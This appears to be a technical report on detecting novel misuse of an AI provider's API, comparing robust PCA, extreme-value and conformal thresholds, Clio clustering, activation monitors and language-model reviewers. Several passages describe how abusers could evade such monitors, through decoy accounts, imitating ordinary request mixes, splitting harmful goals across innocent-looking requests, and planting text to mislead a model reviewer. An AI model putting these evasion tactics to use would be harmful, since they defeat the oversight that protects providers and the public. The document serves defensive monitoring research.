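Since misuse mostly raises counts, the provider could ignore negative entries. This would remove some false alarms, such as those from a customer who has stopped using a feature. The provider should also compare each entry with the usual size of residuals for accounts of similar volume. Otherwise large customers, whose ordinary fluctuations are larger, will fill the top of the list.

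A provider can't tell from the data which score is right. It could keep three lists and divide its reviews among them, but it would still have to guess which misuse matters when deciding how many reviews to give each list.

### A fixed review budget

The simplest way to set a threshold is by how many accounts investigators have time to review. If they can review 200 a week, they take the 200 with the highest scores. The provider doesn't need to know the distribution of scores, but it does have to trust that misuse ranks near the top. If only 100 accounts are abusive, precision can't exceed 50%.

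*Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) includes a similar rule, which flags a fixed percentage of the highest scores when the analyst has a rough idea of how common anomalies are. But a review budget depends on staffing rather than the amount of misuse, so investigators would review 200 accounts in a week without any abuse and the same number during a large campaign.

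Contamination can displace the accounts that most need review, though it can't increase the workload. An abuser could open 200 cheap accounts, give each an unusual but harmless profile, and push the real operation down to rank 201. Grouping nearly identical accounts and reviewing each group once would make this harder.

### Extreme value methods

Extreme value theory describes the upper tail of a distribution, and analysts use it to set thresholds for rare scores. The common peaks-over-threshold method starts from a high preliminary cutoff u and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed it. The fit has a scale σ and a shape ξ, which is larger for heavier tails. If a share p of all scores exceeds u, the threshold for a target rate α is

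T = u + (σ/ξ) · [(p/α)^ξ − 1],

or u + σ · log(p/α) when ξ is zero. Suppose the cutoff leaves 2% of accounts above it and the target is 0.01%. The threshold is then 5.3σ above u if ξ is 0, but 9.4σ above u if ξ is 0.2. A small change in the estimated shape therefore makes a big difference.

The method needs no labels, but someone still has to choose the settings. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fixes them all in advance. It fits the top 2% of scores, requires at least 30 of them, and lets the threshold change by at most 5% from one time window to the next. That limit slows down an abuser who wants to raise the threshold, but the threshold can still rise 80% over twelve windows.

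The fit assumes that the tail contains only legitimate scores. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) fits the tail to normal scores only, which a provider can't do without knowing which accounts are normal. With a million accounts and a false-positive target of 0.01%, about 100 innocent accounts lie above the ideal threshold. The 100 abusive accounts may lie there too, so misuse could make up half of the tail above the threshold. These extra scores make the tail look heavier, which raises the fitted threshold. A stricter target makes the problem worse, but the low base rate makes a strict target necessary.

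*Anomaly Detection in High Dimensional Data* (2019) instead works upwards from the lower-scoring half of the data, which it assumes is typical. This protects the threshold from high-scoring misuse. But if PCP leaves more than half of the accounts with empty rows in S, those accounts all score zero, leaving no spread from which to estimate a tail.

Another variant models the largest score in each block of data. According to *FourStat* (2026), it suits extreme, sporadic anomalies, unlike a distillation campaign that runs every day for three months.

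### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration compares a new account with a reference set of n accounts and makes no assumption about the shape of the tail. The provider learns the ordinary patterns from a separate group of accounts, then scores the reference accounts and the new account in the same way. The new account's p-value is

p = (1 + number of reference accounts that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

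If the provider flags accounts with p at or below α, the chance of flagging an innocent account is at most α. This guarantee holds only if the reference set contains no abusive accounts and innocent new accounts come from the same distribution as the reference accounts.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to control the average share of flagged accounts that are innocent, which determines precision. To flag k of m accounts and keep that share below q, the procedure requires the k-th smallest p-value to be at most kq/m. If the provider wants to flag 100 of a million accounts with at most 10% false alarms, that limit is 1 in 100,000. With n accounts in the reference set, no p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1), so the set needs about 100,000 accounts, all of them clean.

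This guarantee is an average over all the reference sets the provider might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce too many false alarms every week. Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values whose guarantee holds with high probability for the set actually in use, though they sometimes reduce the number of detections.

A reference set of real API accounts will probably contain some misuse. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) found that this usually makes the detector too cautious, because the hidden outliers have some of the highest outlier scores in the reference set. In tests on six image datasets with 3% contamination, the false alarm rate averaged 0.5% against a target of 1%. A clean reference set would have allowed 55% more detections.

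The loss can be much greater at low target rates. Suppose a reference set of a million accounts contains 100 abusive ones, and they all score higher than the innocent accounts. At a target rate of 0.001%, a new account must rank among the top ten to trigger an alert. A new abusive account whose score is typical of the other 100 would have only a 10% chance of triggering one, even though the scores separate abuse from innocent use perfectly.

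Contamination can also raise the false alarm rate if abusers score lower than innocent accounts, for instance because they imitate ordinary use. But Bashari and colleagues prove a bound that implies the increase is small, from a target of 1% to at most about 1.05% with 5% contamination.

Deleting the highest scores from the reference set is more dangerous, because it also removes unusual but innocent accounts. In the same image tests, deleting the top 3% raised the false alarm rate to 2.7%. Bashari and colleagues instead had someone label the 50 highest-scoring points and removed only the true outliers. This recovered nearly all the lost detections and kept the false alarm rate at 1%. A provider's investigators could do the same, though it depends on their recognising misuse when they see it.

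Conformal calibration is also vulnerable to changes in legitimate traffic. If the reference set contains only established customers, the guarantee doesn't cover new ones. After a product launch, hundreds of early adopters can receive tiny p-values at once, even if the reference set is clean.

### Testing a detector without known attacks

A provider can plant synthetic campaigns in a copy of its traffic by adding invented requests to real rows. It then needs to rerun the whole method, including PCP, because a campaign can change the background, and check which accounts the method flags. The provider can vary the number of accounts, the number of categories and the volume to find where detection fails, and compare the result with the block limit calculated earlier. It can also add planted cases to the investigators' queue without telling them, to test the reviews as well as the ranking.

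Published cases are an obvious model for such plants, but those from Anthropic are exceptional ones that somebody caught.

A second test uses real misuse and holds back one family at a time. The provider might tune lambda and the threshold on scams and influence operations, test on distillation, then repeat this for each family. Paffenroth and colleagues did something similar with stages of one attack. The legitimate traffic should also change between tuning and testing. When Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detectors for DARPA, the detectors' detection rates fell sharply on unknown attacks, but their false alarm rates didn't rise correspondingly. Axelsson suspected this happened because the background traffic had stayed the same, which would favour detectors with too narrow a definition of normal use.

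Comparing a detector with a stronger one takes fewer resources. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that a method in which Claude assesses its own conversations caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Such comparisons can't count misuse that both detectors miss.

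Blind review of randomly chosen accounts could reveal such misuse. Reviewers would see flagged and unflagged accounts mixed together, without scores, so that a high score couldn't influence their judgement. This works well for estimating precision. If 8 of 100 randomly chosen alerts involve abuse, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from about 3.5% to 15%.

Random sampling works badly for estimating how much misuse the detector misses. A random sample of 1,000 accounts from the million has only about a 10% chance of containing any of the 100 abusive accounts. If reviewers find none, the data are compatible with as many as 3,000 abusive accounts. The provider would need to review about 30,000 accounts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one abusive account. It can concentrate its reviews on accounts just below the threshold, but then it learns little about misuse with very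 low scores.

The share of planted cases that a detector catches isn't a statistically reliable estimate of how much novel misuse it would catch, because testers can plant only what they can imagine. A tester who plants surges in single categories will find that PCP works well, but the next real abuser may use an ordinary mixture of requests or do something for which the provider has no category. Holding back a family of real misuse is a harder test, but it still covers only misuse that somebody has already discovered. Failures are more informative, because a detector that misses a planted campaign will probably miss a real one with the same counts.

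### What an investigator needs

An investigator needs more than an account number and a score to begin. With PCP, S shows which category deviates, and L gives the amount that the account's ordinary mixture implies. If a category has a standard deviation of 25 requests, an entry of 9 in S means 225 requests more than expected. An alert could report this together with the account's previous weeks, the figures for similar customers and a few of the requests. Each assessment by Zhang and colleagues includes the type of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. PCP can't supply the type of harm because it only has counts.

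The explanation is also less useful for some scores than for others. An investigator can quickly check a single surge in network scanning but has no obvious place to start with a row sum made up of 100 small deviations.

Sometimes the provider doesn't have the text of the flagged conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system, in public beta since November, for customers with zero retention. It flags misuse spread across many requests, while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. Under such an arrangement, the provider's investigator might need the customer's help to check a flag, which is a problem if the customer is the suspect.

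The response should depend on how strong the evidence is. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn users it suspects of a violation, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, suspending every flagged account would cut off about 11 innocent customers for each abuser. A residual alone justifies a closer look or a question to the customer, but suspension needs evidence from the content, the payment details or a link to known abuse.

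### What false alarms cost innocent customers

At a 1% weekly false alarm rate, 41% of innocent accounts would be flagged at least once in a year if the alarms were independent from week to week. If they were completely dependent, the same 10,000 customers would be flagged every week. Real traffic will probably fall somewhere in between, with some customers under almost permanent review because their work is unusual.

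Each review can expose confidential material. An API account may belong to a hospital, a law firm or a newspaper, and it may carry the conversations of thousands of people who have never dealt with the provider. Investigators can limit the intrusion by looking at counts first and opening a small sample of requests only if the counts remain unexplained. A language model could do the first reading, though customers may object to that too.

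After an investigator clears a customer, the same alarm should not come back. But exempting the whole account would also suppress alarms about anyone who steals its key. Exempting only the category and amount that the investigator checked is safer.

False alarms also fall unevenly across customers. Suppose that 10,000 of the million customers work mainly in rare languages and receive 2,000 of the 10,000 false alarms. Their false alarm rate is 20%, compared with 0.8% for everyone else, but the overall rate is still 1%. The provider would notice this only if it measured the rate separately for each group.

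The provider could then calibrate each group against its own members, so that a Faroese translator is compared with other users of rare languages. This requires classifying customers, in some cases by traits the provider would rather not record, and abusers could try to join a group with a more lenient threshold. Small groups also limit how strict the threshold can be. With 500 reference accounts, the lowest possible conformal p-value is 1/501, or 0.2%. The provider therefore could not set the 0.01% false alarm rate that would make about half of its alerts correct in the million-account example.

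## How other methods look for unseen misuse

Robust PCA gives two accounts with identical counts the same result, regardless of what their owners wrote. Most alternatives either analyze the text or drop the assumption that ordinary use fits a single flat subspace.

### Clustering conversations by meaning

Anthropic built Clio, which sorts conversations by topic, partly to find risks that nobody had anticipated. Clio uses k-means to group summaries of conversations. This algorithm assigns each summary's embedding to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. A model then writes a title for each group, and analysts look through the titles. The analysts don't need examples of abuse, but they have to notice that a title is worrying.

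Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 synthetic chats whose topics they knew. It assigned them to broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

The evidence that Clio finds real abuse consists of individual cases. In one large group of conversations, many accounts asked for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated. In another group, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to start sexually explicit role-play. Clio also led investigators to accounts that resold access to Claude. Anthropic removed the accounts in all three cases.

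Clio's strengths and weaknesses are nearly the reverse of PCP's. In the running example, PCP moves an isolated campaign with 2,000 accounts and ten categories into L, but in Clio the same campaign may form a large, uniform group. One account with one odd category, the case that suits PCP best, can disappear into a Clio group of thousands. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. In ordinary runs, Clio also discards small groups to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of the cutoff. Anthropic turns this filter off for safety investigations.

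Clio can also reveal gaps in existing classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers flagged. The correlation was 0.71. Where the two measures differed, one was probably wrong. For example, the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes, but often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. This check could expose a harm that no classifier covers, as long as the model rates it as concerning.

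### Misuse spread over many requests

Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe another Anthropic method, which they call early research, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A model summarises each interaction, then combines the summaries into a report on the overall pattern of use. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested the method on malicious tasks that an AI agent performed on a computer. Hierarchical summaries improved detection, and the gain was larger with Claude 4 Sonnet as the monitor than with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

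Anthropic also looks at requests together in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), its beta system for customers with zero retention. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials, among other things. A window is useful for detecting stolen keys because, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, requests made with them look ordinary one at a time.

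When EFS finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The customer's security team then reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*). This keeps confidential material away from Anthropic's staff and works well when the customer is the victim, as with a stolen key.

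Anthropic's announcement contains no detection or false alarm rates. The harms it lists are familiar, so EFS is not yet evidence that a provider can find misuse nobody has thought of. OpenAI is developing a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which according to Axios sends the company a narrowly defined safety signal instead of the conversations.

Better measurements exist for misuse split up within one conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In some transcripts, the user divides a harmful goal into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests. Monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished these transcripts from harmless ones with an AUC of 95%.

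However, every monitor was poor at raising its first alarm at the right time, which Pramod and colleagues define as the period from the agent's first harmful commitment until it carries out the overall goal. A weekly run of PCP would usually raise the alarm far too late. It is better suited to misuse that continues for weeks, or to finding accounts whose owners should not get a second chance.

### Linking accounts through what they share

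Link analysis connects accounts that share a payment card, an IP address or another identifier. This helps because an abuser can easily vary the prompts from 2,000 accounts but may find it harder to obtain 2,000 separate cards. The method needs no labelled attacks and works even if every request looks ordinary, but it assumes that abusers reuse something that innocent strangers rarely share.

Office networks, cloud servers and commercial proxies violate that assumption. If one proxy address serves 3,000 accounts, a naive analysis groups 3,000 strangers together. One remedy is to weight each identifier by its rarity, for instance by log(N/d) if d of N accounts use it. Among 10,000 accounts, a card that five of them share gets a weight of 7.6, and the proxy address gets 1.2.

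The public evidence again consists mostly of individual cases, such as DeepSeek's distillation campaign, in which accounts shared payment methods. These cases show that linking accounts can work, but not how many campaigns it misses, because linking can't detect a campaign whose accounts share no identifiers.

Linking accounts could also help PCP with coordinated campaigns. The campaign with 2,000 accounts and ten categories is too large for PCP to put in S. If the provider links the accounts and sums their requests in one row, the campaign covers only ten cells of a table with 8,001 rows. The new limit is 8,001 cells, so an isolated campaign would move from L to S. The provider would have to apply the same rule to all linked groups, including large companies with many accounts, and some of those would become false alarms.

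### Distance from ordinary text and activations

Out-of-distribution detection learns from benign examples what ordinary inputs look like, then scores a new input by its distance from them. PCA's residual is one such distance, but it ignores all movement within the normal subspace. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't. If an observation deviates from the average by zₖ along principal component k, and ordinary observations have variance vₖ in that direction, the distance d is given by

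d² = Σ zₖ²/vₖ.

In the earlier example, ordinary accounts make four coding requests for every three searches. Suppose accounts vary with a standard deviation of 30 along this ratio and 2 across it. An account that adds 120 coding requests and 90 searches keeps the ordinary ratio, so its residual stays at zero. But it has moved 150 along the ratio, which is five standard deviations, and the Mahalanobis distance detects that. An abuser who imitates the ordinary mix would therefore also have to limit the volume. The Mahalanobis distance would also flag large legitimate customers.

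The Mahalanobis distance works best when ordinary data form a single cluster. Nearest-neighbour methods measure how far an account is from the k accounts most similar to it, so they can handle the 200 separate customer types that PCP cannot. They can miss coordinated campaigns, because if more than k accounts behave identically, those accounts are one another's nearest neighbours and all look normal.

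*Trust The Typical* and Liu and colleagues' detector for model extraction attacks both compare the embeddings of new text with those of benign text. A provider could do the same with activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, but the clearest recent result with activations relies on labels. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on over a million labelled chunks of agent activity. The classifier detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, and a language model that read the text detected 72.7%, when both were set to flag at most 5% of benign traces in a validation set. With one additional GPU, the classifier reduced the main model's output speed by 0.6% at 64 concurrent users.

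Activations therefore contain useful information about cyber misuse, and a provider can read them with little compute. But Alfano and colleagues trained their classifier to detect misuse they had already specified. Their result doesn't show that an unfamiliar kind of misuse would produce unusual activations, or that most unusual activations would come from misuse.

### Isolation forests, one-class models and autoencoders

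An isolation forest builds many trees, each by repeatedly splitting a random sample of accounts at a random value of a randomly chosen feature. Unusual accounts tend to be isolated after fewer splits, so the method scores each account by its average number of splits across the trees. It is fast and doesn't assume the data are low rank.

It would be a poor choice for finding one odd entry among 500 categories, though. With the usual sample of 256 accounts, each tree stops after about eight levels. If each split picks one of the 500 categories at random, an account's path through a tree has about a 1.6% chance of using the odd category. The method works better for accounts that are unusual in many categories, which outlier pursuit is also designed to find.

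Sampling helps isolation forest detect small campaigns. A sample of 256 from 10,000 accounts contains, on average, about half an account from a campaign of 20, so the campaign's accounts rarely make one another harder to isolate. A campaign of 2,000 contributes about 51 accounts to the sample, and these take many more splits to separate.

One-class models draw a boundary around the ordinary data. In the best-known version, the one-class support vector machine, the analyst sets an upper limit on the share of training examples that may fall outside the boundary. A provider without labels has to guess this limit, much as it does lambda.

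Autoencoders are neural networks that compress each row into a few numbers and then reconstruct the row from them. Rows with large reconstruction errors count as anomalies. Unlike PCA, an autoencoder can follow curved patterns, but it can also learn to reconstruct attacks if they are in its training data.

*Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues, 2022) tested how contaminated training data affects six neural detectors on three network datasets. Performance was measured by F1-score, which combines precision with the share of attacks detected. On the newest dataset, a plain autoencoder scored 63% after training on clean data, 53% with a contamination ratio of 5%, and 42% with a ratio of 12%. Another detector, DUAD, repeatedly selects normal-looking training examples and learns from those. Contamination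 hardly affected it on one dataset (91.7% against 91.5%), but on the newest its score fell from 67.5% to 43.7%. Nkashama and colleagues used labelled attacks to choose the alarm thresholds, so a provider without labels should expect lower scores.

Robust autoencoders add a sparse part S, as PCP does. The network only has to reconstruct M − S, and S absorbs the entries the network can't reproduce. This should help when the training data contains scattered deviations. But the problem is no longer convex, the analyst still has to choose lambda, and a flexible network may learn the pattern of a coordinated campaign even more easily than PCP does.

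### Sophos: anomalies as examples of harmless behaviour

The security company Sophos tried several of these detectors on malicious command lines, the typed instructions that tell a computer what to run. Gelman and Bergeron describe the experiment, which used data from January 2025, in *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25*. They ran two versions. The full version covered about 50 million unique command lines each day and used hand-designed features, such as how random the characters were. The cheaper version used a daily sample of 4 million and embeddings from a model trained on code.

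Both versions used an isolation forest, a modified k-means and ordinary PCA to find anomalies. PCA flagged commands with large reconstruction errors. Gelman and Bergeron removed near-duplicates and had OpenAI's o3-mini label each remaining anomaly as benign or malicious. Human analysts checked a week of results and found that nearly all the benign labels were correct.

The anomalies turned out to be most useful as examples of unusual but harmless commands. Sophos's classifiers had learned mainly from common, simple ones, so they tended to mistake complicated legitimate commands for attacks. Gelman and Bergeron added the benign anomalies to the training data of two classifiers. One had learned from simple pattern-matching rules, and the other also from test environments, customer data and past investigations. They then measured AUC on a difficult set of commands that experts had labelled:

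| Training data | Classifier with simple rules | Classifier with several sources |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| With anomalies from the full version | 76.9% | 89.4% |
| With anomalies from the cheaper version | 70.8% | 80.6% |

The largest gain was 28 points. On ordinary data from the three weeks after training, every classifier already had an AUC above 99.7%, so there was little left to improve.

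This is evidence against the premise that deviations are mostly misuse. Among tens of millions of commands a day, harmless oddities vastly outnumber attacks. The experiment didn't test robust PCA. Gelman and Bergeron also report no separate results for ordinary PCA, so we can't tell which detector found the most useful examples. A provider could still use S in the same way, by adding unusual legitimate accounts to its classifiers' training data. That would mainly reduce false alarms, and the classifiers would still need labelled examples of misuse.

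### Language models as reviewers

A person or a model has to review the anomalies, and o3-mini did this cheaply for Sophos. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five language models more thoroughly in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, using logs of what programs do on a computer. In one task, the models had to decide whether chunks of up to 400 log lines contained an attack. The logs came from a DARPA exercise, and half of the benign scenarios were false alarms from a real detector.

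| Model | Attacks detected | Benign chunks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 of 5 | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 80% |

The perfect detection rates are less impressive than they look, because Anand and colleagues counted an attack as detected if the model flagged any chunk of it. A model that flags 80% of harmless chunks would probably pass that test by luck. The 8% false-positive rates also add up over a whole scenario. The benign scenarios averaged 14.5 chunks, so if errors were independent, a model with that rate would wrongly flag about 70% of scenarios of that length. A reviewer would have many more chances to make a mistake on an account with thousands of requests.

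All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Choosing one will be hard, though, because a model that does well on one dataset may do worse on another. Llama 4 Maverick made no mistakes on the same task with logs from Anand and colleagues' own laboratory but wrongly flagged a sixth of the benign chunks from DARPA.

The models' explanations suggest that unusual names and high volumes often triggered the false alarms. If a provider uses a language model to check an anomaly detector's output, the two are likely to make some of the same mistakes, because the detector also selects accounts for being unusual. When a model flags too much, its "benign" verdicts are probably more reliable than its "malicious" ones, which fits the accurate benign labels in the Sophos experiment. A provider could therefore let a model clear accounts but require a person to confirm misuse. However, an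 abuser could plant text in requests to mislead the model, and Anand and colleagues did not test deliberate evasion.

### A combined pipeline

Robust PCA could decide which accounts are worth the cost of reading. A plausible pipeline has five steps:

1. **Link accounts.** Merge the rows of accounts that share rare identifiers.
2. **Build a table from metadata.** With 20 models and 24 hours of the day, the provider has 480 columns without reading any text. It could add simple safety counts, such as repeated near-duplicates of refused requests, which *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) treats as a strong sign of attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Comparing the requests would require access to their text, but software could do it automatically.
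3. **Run PCP.** Each week, select the accounts with the highest scores in S, along with any new patterns in L and a random sample of other accounts.
4. **Summarise the content.** Have a language model summarise the selected accounts' requests and clear those with an obvious innocent explanation.
5. **Investigate.** Have people review the remaining accounts, and use the legitimate ones to improve the classifiers.

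If a million accounts each send 1,000 requests a week, processing a week's requests at Clio's 2024 price would cost about $490,000. Processing only the 1% of accounts that PCP ranks highest would cost about $4,900, assuming they send the average number of requests. Long agent requests would raise both figures. But the provider would never read the text of most of the abusive accounts that PCP ranks lower. As language models get cheaper, it may be better to summarise everything and skip the preselection. Metadata would then matter most when the provider can't keep the text, although in that case the provider needs the customer's help with the fourth step.

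A model's false alarms would also leave people with many accounts to check. In the earlier example with a 1% false alarm rate, the detector selects 9,999 innocent accounts and 90 abusive ones. If a model then reviews these and recognises every abusive account but wrongly flags 8% of the innocent ones, people must check about 890 accounts, of which a tenth are abusive. If it wrongly flags 80%, they must check about 8,100, only about a fifth fewer than the detector selected.

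Researchers have tested several parts of this pipeline separately. The Sophos experiment came closest to testing the whole pipeline. It combined ordinary PCA with a language model and improved a classifier, but it used command lines rather than API traffic. Anand and colleagues tested language models on security alerts, and Anthropic has used Clio's groups to find and ban abusive accounts. Applying the first three steps to API traffic is still conjecture. There seems to be no published evidence that PCP on API metadata ranks abusive accounts above legitimate customers with unusual habits.

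A provider could test whether PCP finds more misuse than other methods by selecting 10,000 accounts with PCP, 10,000 with an isolation forest, 10,000 by a simple rule such as the largest weekly increase in requests, and 10,000 at random. Reviewers would check the accounts for misuse without knowing how each was selected. If 100 of the million accounts are abusive, the random group should contain about one of them. PCP would have to find clearly more abusive accounts than the simple rule to justify its extra complexity.
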